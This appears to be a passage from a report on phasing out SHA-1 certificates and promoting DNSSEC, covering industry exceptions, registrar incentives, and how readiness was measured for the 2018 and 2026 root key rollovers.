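Few issuers had to be persuaded, since about a dozen organisations had issued 92% of the SHA-1 certificates that were valid into 2016 or beyond. Once these organisations made SHA-256 the default, site owners got a SHA-256 certificate at their next renewal, even if they knew nothing about hash functions.

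### The objection about older phones

In December 2015, three weeks before certificate authorities had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates, Cloudflare and Facebook asked for an exception. Cloudflare had tested browsers connecting to its network and found that 1.69% could not handle SHA-2, which by its estimate affected more than 37 million people. The share was 0.74% in the United States but 6.08% in China and 5.39% in Cameroon. Most of these people used old Android phones or early versions of Windows XP. Alex Stamos, Facebook's head of security, put the share at 3 to 7% (The Register, 2015) and feared that encryption would decline in developing countries.

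When Mozilla moved its own website to a SHA-2 certificate, Firefox downloads fell because people with old browsers could no longer open the download page.

Cloudflare and Facebook had each built servers that detect what a browser supports and send SHA-1 certificates only to browsers that need them. The two companies proposed a new class of "Legacy Verified" certificate, which authorities could issue only to organisations that did this properly. Modern browsers would still stop accepting SHA-1.

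Mill (2015) replied in *Concerns with the proposal for LV certificates* that the plan would expose the whole web to a prolonged risk with no end date and do nothing to replace the old devices. His point was strongest for 2016, when current browsers still accepted SHA-1 and a forger could have used any newly issued certificate against their users. Once those browsers rejected SHA-1, the remaining danger would have been to people with old devices, who might reasonably have preferred weak protection to none.

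In *Concerns with the proposal for LV certificates*, Vik (2015), of the browser maker Opera, said that Cloudflare should have counted the devices that could not run any browser with SHA-2, and that free ones existed for Windows XP and the vast majority of phones. The PKI Consortium, which represents certificate authorities, added that most large sites had already switched, so people with old browsers had already had to find a workaround.

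The proposal failed, and the damage seems to have been smaller than its supporters feared. Facebook stopped serving SHA-1 certificates in early November 2016 and saw "no measurable impact", according to SecurityWeek's *Facebook Ready to Retire SHA-1*. But by then many people had had another year to replace their phones, and Facebook could not tell from its own traffic how many had given up on other sites in the meantime.

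### Payment terminals

A card terminal in a shop uses the internet to contact a payment company's server, and it too checks the server's certificate. Some payment companies bought these certificates from the same authorities that serve websites, so the ban on new SHA-1 certificates applied to those companies as well. But a terminal has no browser to warn the shopkeeper, and many older terminals could not process SHA-2.

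In February 2016 Worldpay, a large payment processor, found that it had not renewed some certificates before the deadline. Markham (2016) told Mozilla's security list in *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance* that the company needed nine SHA-1 certificates within days to keep more than 10,000 terminals around the world working. Mozilla agreed on condition that the process was fully public and served only the move to SHA-2. In its announcement, Mozilla complained that Worldpay had asked less than two weeks before it needed the certificates, although the deadline had been public for years.

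Another processor, First Data, asked for the same exception that September. Mozilla granted it only for certificates expiring by the end of the year, and Mozilla's *SHA-1 exception request* (2016) mentions fairness to companies that had upgraded on time. First Data also planned to switch its servers to SHA-2 for short periods on varying days. Outdated terminals could not take payments during these periods, which should prompt their owners to act (*SHA-1 exception request*, 2016). The ARPANET's managers had used the same method when they rejected NCP for a few hours at a time.

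Visa could have set a deadline for the terminals themselves. It told manufacturers to stop selling models that didn't support SHA-2 by 30 April 2017, but let shops keep using the ones they had indefinitely. Markham (2016), in *SHA-1 exception request*, pointed out that this was nearly six years after NIST had advised against SHA-1.

### Backdated certificates

Sleevi's warning about false issue dates proved right within eighteen months. WoSign, a Chinese authority, kept issuing SHA-1 certificates after 1 January 2016 but dated them December 2015 so that browsers would treat them as issued before the ban. Mozilla's bug tracker lists 64 of them, plus two that another authority, StartCom, issued to a company called Tyro. Both authorities had voted for the ban in 2014.

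Mozilla detected WoSign's backdating through timestamps from public certificate logs. Many authorities submit certificates to these logs, which return a signed timestamp that the authority can include in the certificate. Mozilla found WoSign certificates with an issue date in December 2015 but log timestamps from after 1 January 2016. An authority that kept its certificates out of the logs would have been harder to catch.

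In *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Mozilla announced that Firefox would reject certificates either company issued after 21 October 2016. Whalley (2016) set the same date for Chrome in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, but Chrome would keep accepting some older certificates for a time so that their owners could move to another authority. Apple took similar action. SHA-1 was only part of the case against WoSign, which had also issued a certificate for a domain belonging to the software site GitHub without permission and hidden its purchase of StartCom.

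This punishment also relied on the issue date that the offender itself wrote into each certificate. The browser makers therefore threatened to immediately reject all of the two companies' certificates if they found any more backdating. Much of the harm would have fallen on the companies' customers, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

### Where SHA-1 remained

SHA-1 lasted longer in places where a browser could not refuse it or had no strong reason to. Companies that run private certificate authorities for their internal sites could set Chrome to accept SHA-1 until 2019, and Microsoft did not block such certificates. Servers also sign part of the exchange that opens each secure connection, separately from the certificate. Chromium's *TLS SHA-1 Server Signatures* shows that Chrome accepted SHA-1 in these signatures until version 117, released in 2023.

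Git, the program most software developers use to track changes to code, identifies each saved version by a hash. *SHA-1 Collisions*, a university seminar post by Team Cinnamon, lists Git among the systems that still used SHA-1 in 2017. Git added a check for known types of collision that year and an option to use SHA-256 in 2020. But projects in the new format could not exchange work with those in the old one, so the first to convert would have been cut off from its collaborators. Developers also had no intermediary like the browser, which could enforce a cut-off date by rejecting websites' SHA-1 certificates.

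DNSSEC's validating resolvers can reject a bad signature, but they put little pressure on domain holders to abandon SHA-1. Under the DNSSEC standards, a resolver that does not support a domain's signing method treats the domain as unsigned. Users still reach the site, and its owner may never notice that it has lost the protection. In contrast, a browser that refuses a certificate interrupts the visit, so the owner soon hears about it.

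In December 2022, the US standards agency NIST announced that SHA-1 should be out of use by 31 December 2030, seventeen years after the agency's deadline for ending its use in signatures. Some of this delay is reasonable, because a collision matters only where an attacker can gain by preparing two files in advance, and many uses of a hash function don't offer that opportunity.

Even certificate authorities had not completely stopped using SHA-1 by 2026. Some still had valid SHA-1 intermediate certificates, which they use to sign websites' certificates, and some used SHA-1 to sign their lists of cancelled certificates. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026) required them to revoke those intermediates and stop signing new lists with SHA-1 by 15 September 2026. It passed unanimously in January, with the votes of 26 authorities and four browser makers. Website visitors rarely see either kind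 of file, which may be why nobody had insisted on the change earlier. The ballot still allows SHA-1 hashes for identifying an authority, because another internet standard requires them.

### Whether the web had a central authority

No single organisation ran the retirement of SHA-1. The CA/Browser Forum is voluntary, and a ballot needs two thirds of the certificate authorities' votes and more than half of the browser makers', so either group can block a ballot. But a browser maker can reject a certificate without the Forum's consent, and an authority that the main browsers reject has almost nothing left to sell. Mozilla decides which authorities Firefox trusts, and it requires them to follow the Forum's rules and a few of its own.

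During the vote, Markham (2014) remarked in *Ballot 118* that a rule made by the Forum was basically the same as one made by the browsers. He assumed that each site had to work in the latest browsers and could present only one certificate. A year later, Cloudflare and Facebook removed the one-certificate limit with servers that could send either a SHA-1 certificate or a newer one. They still depended on authorities to supply the SHA-1 certificates, and those authorities depended on the browser makers' approval.

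In this respect the web was much more like the ARPANET than Bitcoin, and its success in retiring SHA-1 is weak evidence that a cut-off date would work where nobody has such power. But the browser makers were rivals, and none could be sure of keeping its users. Mill thought Google was taking a substantial risk, because people who can't open an important site tend to blame the browser and switch to another. Opera announced within a week of Sleevi's proposal that it would follow Chrome, and Mozilla and Microsoft planned to reject SHA-1 at about the same time. If one popular browser had kept accepting it, site owners could have told visitors to use that one. Microsoft's browsers accepted it for about three months after Chrome stopped, but by then so little traffic used SHA-1 that few sites had a reason to send visitors to them.

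## Lowering the cost of adoption: DNSSEC

Browser makers could penalize websites that kept SHA-1, but no major browser blocks a website because its domain lacks DNSSEC. Promoters of DNSSEC have mostly tried to lower the cost of adopting it, by paying companies to install it or automating the work.

### How a resolver checks an answer

A domain that uses DNSSEC normally has two pairs of keys. In each pair, a private key makes signatures and a public key lets anyone check them. The zone-signing key signs the domain's ordinary records, such as the address of its web server. The key-signing key signs only the list of the domain's public keys. The directory one level up publishes a hash of the key-signing key, called the DS record. The domain's owner can replace the zone-signing key without involving that directory, but must get the directory to change the DS record when replacing the key-signing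 key.

*A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij et al., 2017) describes how a validating resolver looks up example.com. The resolver starts with its trust anchor, the root's public key-signing key, and uses it to check the root's list of keys. It uses another key on that list to verify the root's signature on the DS record for .com. It then hashes .com's key-signing key and compares the result with the DS record. If they match, it repeats these steps one level down, and finally checks example.com's signature on the address. The chain of trust breaks if any link is missing or wrong.

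If .com has no DS record for example.com, the resolver treats the domain as unsigned and accepts its answers without checking them. The .com directory also signs statements that a record does not exist, so an attacker can't disable DNSSEC for a domain by hiding its DS record. A resolver can therefore find out whether a domain is signed, and reject forgeries without cutting its users off from unsigned domains. In Ozment and Schechter's email example, by contrast, Bob could not tell whether an unsigned message from Alice was a forgery.

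### Why each half waits for the other

DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain is signed and the user's resolver checks the signature. If 10% of lookups are for signed domains and 40% of users have validating resolvers, DNSSEC covers about 4% of lookups, assuming the two are unrelated. Domain owners therefore have little reason to sign, and internet providers little reason to check signatures, while adoption on the other side is low.

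The risk of mistakes makes both domain owners and resolver operators more reluctant to adopt DNSSEC. Signatures expire, so the owner's software has to keep renewing them. If it stops, or if the owner changes the key-signing key without updating the DS record, validating resolvers reject the domain's answers and their users can't reach the site. Other people still can, which makes the fault harder to notice and easy to blame on the provider that validates. An owner who never signs avoids this risk and sees no penalty, unlike the owners of sites that Chrome marked with a red cross for failing to upgrade.

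### Who checks and who signs

APNIC measures checking through online advertisements, as it does for IPv6. Each advertisement makes the user's device look up a name with a deliberately broken signature, and if the device can't load it, the user's resolver is probably checking signatures. APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) says the aim is to count users rather than resolvers, since one resolver may serve millions of people. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that 36% of the world's users were behind resolvers that check signatures in 2025. That share has probably risen to around 40% since. Only 7% of domains had a working link from the directory above them.

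The continental figures for October 2025 come from Jantzen and Thomassen (2025), in *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation*.

| Continent | Users behind validating resolvers | Change since 2023, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 54% | +11 |
| Europe | 48% | +8 |
| Africa | 46% | +15 |
| Americas | 37% | +4 |
| Asia | 32% | +4 |

Africa has since overtaken Europe's 2025 level of DNSSEC validation. CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover* gives two estimates for September 2026, 53% from ICANN and 55% from APNIC. ICANN's figure has risen more than 140% in five years, which implies it started at about 22%. Ghana's share rose from roughly 20% to 98%, mostly because the mobile company MTN turned on validation in its resolvers. MTN also contributed to the rise in Nigeria, where the share is now about 60%.

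Other jumps happened the same way. The American provider Comcast was checking signatures for all its customers by January 2012, and Google's public resolver followed in March 2013. When KPN enabled checking in the Netherlands in about 2021, it covered 30 to 40% of the country's internet users at once, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*.

However, a provider can't sign its customers' domains for them. The root has no DS record for .gh, Ghana's top-level domain, so a Ghanaian user's resolver has no chain of trust for checking a .gh domain.

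Signing varies even more than checking. Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues found in *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* that 51.6% of .nl domains and 46.7% of .se domains published DNSSEC keys at the end of 2016, compared with 0.7% in .com. York (2016) reported in *Over 50% of .CZ domains now signed with DNSSEC!* that the Czech domain, .cz, had just passed 50%. York's figures for .nl and .se differ from these by several points, but the gap with .com is far larger. By early 2023, about seven million .com names were signed, or about 4%, while .nl was close to 60% (SIDN's *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security*). Whisper Security, a company that tracks DNSSEC, reports that 4.7% of 209 million names in .com and other generic domains are signed.

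### Buying domains to see what went wrong

Chung and colleagues bought domains from 30 registrars and tried to set up DNSSEC as a customer would. Twenty were the most popular registrars, and the other ten had the most domains with DNSSEC keys. The researchers combined this experience with daily scans of about 149 million domains over seven to 21 months, depending on the directory.

DNSSEC is easiest to set up when the registrar also runs the domain's name servers, because the registrar can then create the keys, sign the records and submit the DS record itself. Only three of the twenty most popular registrars offered this. GoDaddy charged $35 a year, and 0.02% of its domains had DNSSEC. OVH offered it free on request, and 25.9% of its domains had it. Their customers may have differed in other ways, but charging $35 a year for a benefit the buyer can't see was a poor way to spread a security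 fix.

An owner who used nameservers not run by the registrar had to give the registrar a DS record. Eleven of the twenty registrars accepted one, but only two checked that it matched the domain's key, so a copying error could have taken the site offline for users of validating resolvers. At one registrar, a support agent installed the researchers' record on a stranger's domain. Two of the three registrars that took records by email did not verify the sender, which could have let an attacker install a false record. Cloudflare ran the nameservers for many domains but could not submit their DS records, and about 40% of the owners who turned on DNSSEC there never got the record to their registrar.

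In the other 2017 study, Chung and colleagues followed the .com, .net and .org domains for 21 months and found that 31% of those with DNSSEC keys lacked records that a resolver needs to verify them, nearly always the DS record. A few large hosting companies had signed tens of thousands of domains without submitting this record, so signing left their customers no safer. Some also used the same key for many domains. The theft of one such key would have exposed more than 132,000 domains.

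The same study tested 59,513 resolvers. Although 83% requested signatures, only 12% checked them. Earlier researchers had used such requests to estimate how many resolvers supported DNSSEC, so they greatly overestimated adoption.

A later scan suggests that signing has become more reliable. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025) examined 287.6 million domains and found that 5.5% were correctly signed, 0.2% failed validation and 1.1% had signatures but no DS record. About 19% of the domains with some form of DNSSEC therefore gave no protection, compared with nearly a third in 2017. The samples differ, since the newer one includes many country-code domains. One website builder, Wix, also accounted for more than a third of the missing DS records, possibly because it was running a trial.

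### What the discounts bought

The Czech registry, which runs the .cz directory, began promoting DNSSEC in 2009. It gave registrars free training, help with marketing and larger rebates for signed domains. By October 2011, 17% of .cz domains were signed (CircleID, 2011). The Dutch registry later offered registrars €0.28 a year for each correctly signed domain, and the Swedish registry offered 10 kronor, or about $1.10.

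An individual owner would hardly notice €0.28 a year per domain, but a registrar with 100,000 .nl domains could earn €28,000 a year by automating the work once. If every .nl domain with keys at the end of 2016 had qualified, the scheme would have cost the Dutch registry about €820,000 a year. In Ozment and Schechter's terms, this is a subsidy, and it went to registrars, who could cover the most domains with a single decision.

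For about three years, Norway's registry gave registrars a 10% discount on domains that stayed signed with DNSSEC. It also changed its contract so that registrars could sign domains without asking each customer. According to SIDN, most of the signing happened within months, and the share of signed domains held up after the discount ended. In September 2018, ten registrars managed 98.4% of Norway's signed domains.

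SIDN, the Dutch registry, says discounts are the main cause of high adoption, but it is judging its own scheme, and the successful registries also trained registrars and helped develop DNSSEC software. Registrars that sold domains both with and without a discount provide better evidence. Chung and colleagues found that KPN fully deployed DNSSEC only for .nl domains, and the Swedish company Loopia only for .se. Both also signed their .com domains but did not submit the DS records.

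Both companies sold .com domains through a partner that might not have supported DNSSEC. To test this, the researchers bought a .com domain from each company and moved it to their own servers. Each company submitted a DS record when the researchers asked for one. Both could therefore complete DNSSEC setup for .com domains, but apparently did so by default only where someone paid them.

These discounts led to correct signing, at least in the sense that resolvers could verify the signatures. The Dutch and Swedish registries tested every signed domain daily, and a Dutch registrar with more than 14 failures in six months risked losing future discounts. The Dutch company Antagonist had DNSSEC fully working on 95.4% of its .nl domains, and Sweden's Binero on 92.9% of its .se domains. For .com, .net and .org domains, their shares were 52.7% and 37.8%, respectively. Without the daily tests, a registrar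 could have collected the discount for signatures that nobody could verify, like those Loopia's .com customers had.

The tests checked whether the keys, signatures and DS records were correct, which does not guarantee that the keys were strong or unique. Loopia used 199 key-signing keys for more than 133,000 domains in .com, .net and .org. The study did not examine whether Loopia also shared keys among the .se domains that earned the discount.

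Discounts sometimes increased DNSSEC adoption in domains outside the scheme. SIDN attributes a rise in signed .com and .eu domains to TransIP, a Dutch registrar that switched on DNSSEC to earn the .nl discount. But by 2023, adoption in .nl was growing by only one or two percentage points a year, perhaps because the registrars willing to sign for €0.28 had already done so.

The US government had the authority to require its agencies to sign their domains. Almost 90% of .gov domains were signed in 2016, compared with under 1% of .com domains (CircleID (2017)). The mandate did little to spread DNSSEC elsewhere, much as the card companies' rule for merchants had failed to spread HTTPS across the web. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* reports a 2026 check of 905 domains in twelve sectors. Government sites outside the US mandate had the highest adoption rate, at only 33.8%.

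### Signing by default

A hosting company can also sign every domain without waiting for its customers to ask. In March 2015 the Dutch company PCExtreme raised the share of its .com, .net and .org domains with working DNSSEC from 0.44% to 98.3% in ten days. Misell and colleagues found that the two largest operators that sign by default, OVH and the former Google Domains, had 44% and 45% of their domains correctly signed. They think many customers saw DNSSEC as a liability and turned it off. Some of OVH's unsigned domains may also date from before it made signing the default.

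GoDaddy ran 56.4 million of the domains in that scan and had secured 0.2% of them. If it alone signed the rest correctly, the secured share of the whole sample would rise from 5.5% to about 25%. But .com has no discount comparable to the Dutch one to encourage this, and an error in such a large change could make millions of customers' sites unreachable.

### Automatic updates of the DS record

A 2014 standard lets the company running a domain's servers update the DS record without involving the owner. The company publishes the new details among the domain's own records, signed with the old key. The registry, which runs the directory above, reads them, checks the signature and replaces the DS record. A domain new to DNSSEC has no old key for the registry to rely on, so a 2024 addition has the company also publish the details under the names of its own servers, which already have DNSSEC.

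Registries including those for .cz, .se and Switzerland's .ch already automate DNSSEC updates. Registries for generic domains need ICANN's approval to do the same, and .com alone has 159.4 million names, 42% of the world's total. APNIC compares this to website certificates before Let's Encrypt automated them. But browser warnings also pressured sites to adopt HTTPS, and DNSSEC has nothing similar.

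Automation can also spread a mistake faster, so engineers have agreed on safeguards. *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation* (Sheng and Thomassen, 2026) requires the registry or registrar making the change to check that all the domain's servers give the same details and that the domain would still pass validation afterwards. If either check fails, the registry or registrar must cancel the update. The document also recommends that resolvers keep a new DS record for only 5 to 15 minutes at first. Resolvers normally store it for longer, so a site could stay unreachable long after its owner had corrected an error, and APNIC says this risk put cautious operators off DNSSEC.

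On 12 October 2026, ICANN opened a consultation on a faster way for generic registries to get approval to automate DS records (CircleID's *ICANN Opens Consultation on Security Requirements for DNSSEC DS Automation*). The consultants who assessed the plan found no major risks if registries meet seven requirements, one of which lets registrars opt out (Domain Brief's *Ein Gutachten hält die automatische Pflege von DS-Einträgen bei gTLDs für sicher*).

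If automation supplied every DS record that Misell and colleagues found missing, the share of domains signed correctly would rise only from 5.5% to 6.6%. Some of the owners of the affected domains had turned DNSSEC off deliberately. A larger increase would require hosting companies to start signing the other 93%. Automation makes signing cheaper and safer, but it gives these companies no new reason to do it.

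### The case for giving up

In APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), chief scientist Geoff Huston asked whether to abandon DNSSEC. His main argument is that encrypted web connections already provide more useful protection. If a false DNS answer sends a user to the wrong machine, that machine normally has no valid certificate for the site, so the browser refuses the connection without having to check whether the address was genuine. By one large provider's count, over 97% of web requests already had this protection.

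Huston also thinks the incentives are wrong. A website that sets up encryption benefits directly. With DNSSEC, the operators of directories and resolvers bear much of the cost, while an application usually can't tell whether anyone checked the answer. The application must also verify the website itself anyway. Signatures make DNS answers longer, which can slow lookups or make them fail. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other large companies had left their most heavily used domains unsigned.

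He estimated that DNSSEC checking took place only about 1% of the time, since about a third of users had validating resolvers and 3.2% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver were for signed domains. The share of queries for signed domains has since risen to 10.36%, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), so the same calculation now gives about 4%. That weakens his claim that DNSSEC is making no progress, though roughly half of a recent jump in signed queries had already reversed.

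Some readers were more critical of DNSSEC than Huston. Dave Taylor commented that criminals make their money without forging DNS answers, so DNSSEC defends against an attack that hardly anyone uses. Uwe Ohse pointed out that DNSSEC doesn't hide which sites people visit, and that users have to trust their provider's resolver to do the checking.

Other readers objected that the DNS carries more than web addresses. Shreyas Zare noted that email systems use it to find out which servers may send mail for a domain, and that DNSSEC can stop attackers from downgrading the encryption between mail servers. Huston replied that with so few signed domains, nobody designing a new service would make it depend on DNSSEC. He still wanted the DNS protected, and suggested simpler designs, such as sending all the signatures a resolver needs in one reply.

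The most serious objection is that web encryption relies on the DNS. Before issuing a certificate, an authority usually checks that the applicant controls the domain, often by looking up a DNS record. An attacker who can send the authority a false DNS answer may obtain a genuine certificate for someone else's site, and browsers will accept it. Since March 2026, certificate authorities have had to check DNSSEC signatures on domains that have them. Owners who sign their domains are now better protected against this attack, even if none of their sites' visitors use a validating resolver.

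## Testing readiness and reaching operators who have not upgraded

ICANN has twice replaced the trust anchor, the root key from which every DNSSEC check starts, in October 2018 and on 11 October 2026. A resolver that has only the old key after such a change can't verify the root's list of keys, so every lookup fails, even for an unsigned domain. Its users have almost no working internet until someone repairs it. ICANN therefore needed to know beforehand how many resolvers were ready, but it doesn't run them and can't inspect them.

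Nobody was known to have broken the old key on either occasion. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives two reasons for changing keys anyway. The longer a key stays in use, the longer attackers have to work on it, and the people who manage keys need practice replacing them.

### How a resolver gets a new key

The root has no directory above it that could authenticate a new key, so ICANN adds the new key to the root's own list and signs the list with the old key. A resolver that follows the automatic procedure detects the new key, checks the signature and starts a timer. If the new key is still listed and verifiable after 30 days, the resolver stores it as a second trust anchor. ICANN can then start signing with the new key. Some months later, it marks the old key as revoked so that resolvers delete it.

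Resolvers can also get the key in a software update, according to *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* from IANA, the part of ICANN that looks after the root. Operators can install the key by hand as well.

The automatic procedure sometimes fails for ordinary reasons. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) advises administrators to check that automatic updates are on and that the resolver has permission to write to the directory where it stores its keys. Without that permission, a resolver can receive the new key every day for a month and fail to save it. Other resolvers depend on the keys that came with their software, which may be years old. In July 2026, about 3.5% of the resolvers that report their keys still had the one from 2010, which ICANN revoked in 2019. Verisign had already observed such resolvers in March 2025, and APNIC suggested that operating system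 updates might still be supplying the old key.

The ARPANET's managers found unprepared sites by blocking the old protocol for a few hours. ICANN had no equivalent test. As Huston explained before the first root key change, nobody can set up a trial in which lookups depend on the new key before the root actually uses it.

### Two ways to measure readiness

Some resolvers report their own trust anchors by putting the identification numbers of the keys they hold into a query to the root servers, whose operators count the results. The software generates these reports automatically, so they are more trustworthy than the signals from Bitcoin miners who had not installed the upgrade they signalled for. But a resolver on one person's laptop counts as much as one that serves millions of people, and many resolvers send no reports.

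APNIC's user test runs through advertisements that make the user's device look up a specially constructed name. A resolver that supports the test gives a normal answer if it has a particular key and an error if it does not. A companion name reverses the two results. If the device then tries to fetch an image from the address, APNIC infers that the lookup succeeded.

| | Resolver reports | User test |
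|---|---|---|
| Unit | Resolvers | Users |
| Who collects the results | Root server operators | APNIC |
| Main blind spots | Resolvers that send no reports, and the number of users behind each one | Users with any resolver that does not support the test |
| Just before the 2018 change | 5% lacked the new key | About 4% of users with a usable result lacked it |
| Before the 2026 change | Over 95% had the new key (July) | Slightly under half of users with a usable result had it (April) |

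### The first change, a year late

ICANN had planned the first key change for 11 October 2017. The resolver reports were new, and the first analysis of them, in September, was alarming: between 5% and 10% of the measured signal indicated a failure to trust the new key, according to APNIC's *The uncertainty of measuring the DNS* (2018). ICANN postponed the change for a year.

Much of the alarm came from bad data. Wessels and Arends, who work for Verisign and ICANN, recall that some resolvers reported keys that nobody had ever used for the root. Others seemed to have the new key one time and only the old key the next, which might happen when several resolvers share an address. But the investigation also found that some software developers had never added the new key to their programs. ICANN and Verisign used the extra year to contact these developers and the operators who seemed unready.

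APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) shows that as more resolvers began reporting, the share with only the old key climbed to 20%. It began to fall only in May 2018 and was 5% two days before the rescheduled rollover. ICANN went ahead, and later wrote in *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) that it had expected some operators to be unready no matter how hard it tried to find them.

At the end of October, 4% of the reporting sources still had only the old key. By then, a resolver in that state would have been unable to answer its users for more than two weeks, so most of these reports were probably wrong or came from machines that nobody depended on.

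ICANN announced on 15 October that disruption had been minimal. Warren Kumari, an engineer who had helped design both readiness signals, congratulated ICANN on the mailing list, saying the switch had gone "much much much better" than he had predicted (Kumari (2018), in *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed*).

### Who lost service in 2018

ICANN had heard of only two internet providers with outages that might have been connected to the change. APNIC looked for others in its advertising data. A user whose resolver has failed can't load advertisements, so an affected network should receive fewer than usual. The Irish provider Eir, which had a widely reported DNS outage, received less than half its usual number on 13 October.

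APNIC examined 233 networks that produced enough results and had many users behind validating resolvers. In 35 of them, the number of those users fell by at least a third. The 35 networks served about 0.5% of the world's internet users, and 46% of their users disappeared from the data, or roughly 0.24% of users worldwide. APNIC could not confirm that the new key caused every drop, and its filter left out small networks. Even so, relying on complaints would have missed most of the likely failures.

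A team that planned the change had recommended going back a step if it was still harming at least 0.5% of users after 72 hours. The wait allowed time for delayed failures to appear, because a resolver can keep a copy of the old key list for up to 48 hours and works normally until that copy expires.

Operators with a broken resolver could restore service by installing the new key or by turning DNSSEC checking off. Three of the 35 networks appear to have turned it off and left it off. The table uses APNIC's daily counts of test results to compare one of them, Coqui-Net, with two research networks that recovered.

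| Network | Results before | During | After | Share validating before | Share validating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP, Brazil | 1,062 | 94 | 991 | 31% | 28% |
| PERN, Pakistan | 1,553 | 388 | 1,393 | 39% | 39% |
| Coqui-Net, Puerto Rico | 1,789 | 1,673 | 1,988 | 92% | 2% |

Nearly all of Coqui-Net's customers lost the protection that the key exists to provide, yet it would have ranked first if the change were judged by whether people could get online. It lost only 6% of its results during the change and had more than before afterwards. Turning off checking would also have removed Coqui-Net from later counts of unready resolvers, since a resolver that checks nothing doesn't need the key.

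A worldwide total would also have hidden this. The share of users behind validating resolvers rose from about 14% to 15% over the same days because gains elsewhere outweighed the losses. Whoever manages such a change needs to record beforehand which networks have the protection and check them again afterwards.

### The second change, 21 months in preparation

ICANN originally planned to replace the key every three years. The pandemic interrupted the ceremonies at which officials meet in person to handle the root's keys. ICANN then had to abandon a key made in 2023 because the manufacturer was ending support for the secure hardware that stored it. The next key, made in 2024, appeared on IANA's website that July and in the root's list on 11 January 2025, 21 months before its first use.

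The long wait gave software vendors time to distribute the replacement key. IANA also wanted most resolvers to already hold it so that IANA could switch early in an emergency, such as the theft of the current key.

According to resolver reports, adoption of the new key went almost exactly as planned. A few operators installed the key by hand in 2024, and adoption jumped on 10 February 2025, when the 30-day timers ran out. After about 500 days, more than 95% of the reporting resolvers had the key. Wessels and Arends found that the adoption curve closely matched the one for the first key change, except that the earlier curve had a strange dip in 2017 and 2018.

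APNIC's user test gave a very different result in April 2026, confirming the new key for only 17% of users behind validating resolvers. The figure was low partly because many resolvers do not support the test. APNIC first had to establish that all of a user's resolvers checked signatures and responded correctly to queries about the old key. Even among users who passed this check, slightly fewer than half seemed to have the new key, which APNIC called improbable.

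On 20 April it added another question, using a name whose lookup should fail if the resolver has the new key. The confirmed share fell from 17% to 12%, while 7% now clearly appeared to lack the key. Many of the rest gave contradictory answers. Adding a question to an advertisement could not have removed keys from resolvers, so at least part of the result came from the test itself.

The test depends on error messages, but DNS software responds to an error by trying again. If one resolver returns an error because it lacks the key, the user's device may ask a second resolver that does not support the test and get a normal answer. Resolvers also forward queries to one another without leaving a record, so APNIC can't tell which of them produced the result. APNIC sees only whether the browser tried to fetch the image. If 100 users all have ready resolvers but 10 close the page before the browser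 gets to the image for the new key, the test would count those 10 as lacking the key.

The two signals disagreed partly because one counted resolvers and the other counted users. A few large, badly run resolvers could leave millions of users at risk even when 95% of resolvers were ready. APNIC's 7% was also large enough to matter. About 36% of the world's users were behind validating resolvers in 2025, so 7% of that group would be 2.5% of all users, five times the threshold for reversing the first change.

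Operators could also check whether their own resolvers were ready. Five days before the change, Cloudflare's *The keys to the Internet change on October 11, 2026* (2026) explained how anyone could do this using the special names. The test is better suited to this than to estimating readiness worldwide, because an operator knows which resolver is answering and can repeat the test.

### What happened on 11 October 2026

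The new key began signing at 14:00 UTC. ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports no sign of widespread disruption. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan but that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS.

Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found a few such cases on support forums. An administrator of mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older wrote that signed domains had stopped working and that email was piling up. An Asus customer found that his router's built-in software knew only the old key. Neither ran a large internet provider, and outreach campaigns are least likely to find owners of equipment like theirs. By the Tuesday morning, no one had posted about the change on a mailing list where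 DNS operators discuss faults.

The lack of reports of major disruption makes a large outage unlikely. Some operators could still have restored service by turning DNSSEC off, as Coqui-Net apparently did in 2018, because their users would then have had little to complain about.

### When to postpone

ICANN postponed the first root key change because of a signal that turned out to be mostly noise, and kept to its date for the second although another signal looked worse. Both decisions were reasonable. In 2017 nobody had yet replaced the root key, the measurements were new, and a working key could stay in service for another year at little risk. The delay also led to repairs. APNIC thinks many more users would probably have been affected without the outreach campaign, although this cannot be tested.

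By 2026 ICANN could compare the resolver reports with those from an earlier successful change, and they followed the same trend. More time would not have made the user test more reliable, because its errors came from the way the DNS handles failed lookups. A delay is worthwhile if it will resolve an uncertainty or let somebody repair identifiable systems. It does much more harm when attackers can already exploit the old version, because every user stays exposed until the remaining operators upgrade.

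An upgrade is also less risky when it can be reversed. The 2017 key stopped signing in October 2026, but ICANN does not plan to revoke it until 11 January 2027. Until then, resolvers that trust both keys would accept the old one if ICANN had to return to it.

Silence from operators was hard to interpret in both years. In 2018 only about 3% of the users behind validating resolvers had software that recognised the user test, which was a few months old. Administrators of these resolvers installed updates promptly. The resolvers most likely to miss a new key ran older software and reported nothing. A silent operator may be ready, may have a resolver that will fail, or may not use DNSSEC at all. It would be a mistake to treat silence as readiness, or to treat it as failure when so few resolvers broke. It makes sense to find the silent networks with the most users and contact them first.

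For the next change, resolvers will have to support a new signature method as well as hold a new key. ICANN plans to generate a key for that method in 2027 and retire the present method in 2029.

### Telling operators that they have a problem

ICANN did not set aside a comparison group of operators that it would not contact, so nobody can say how much its outreach achieved. Researchers have run controlled experiments on outreach about other security faults.

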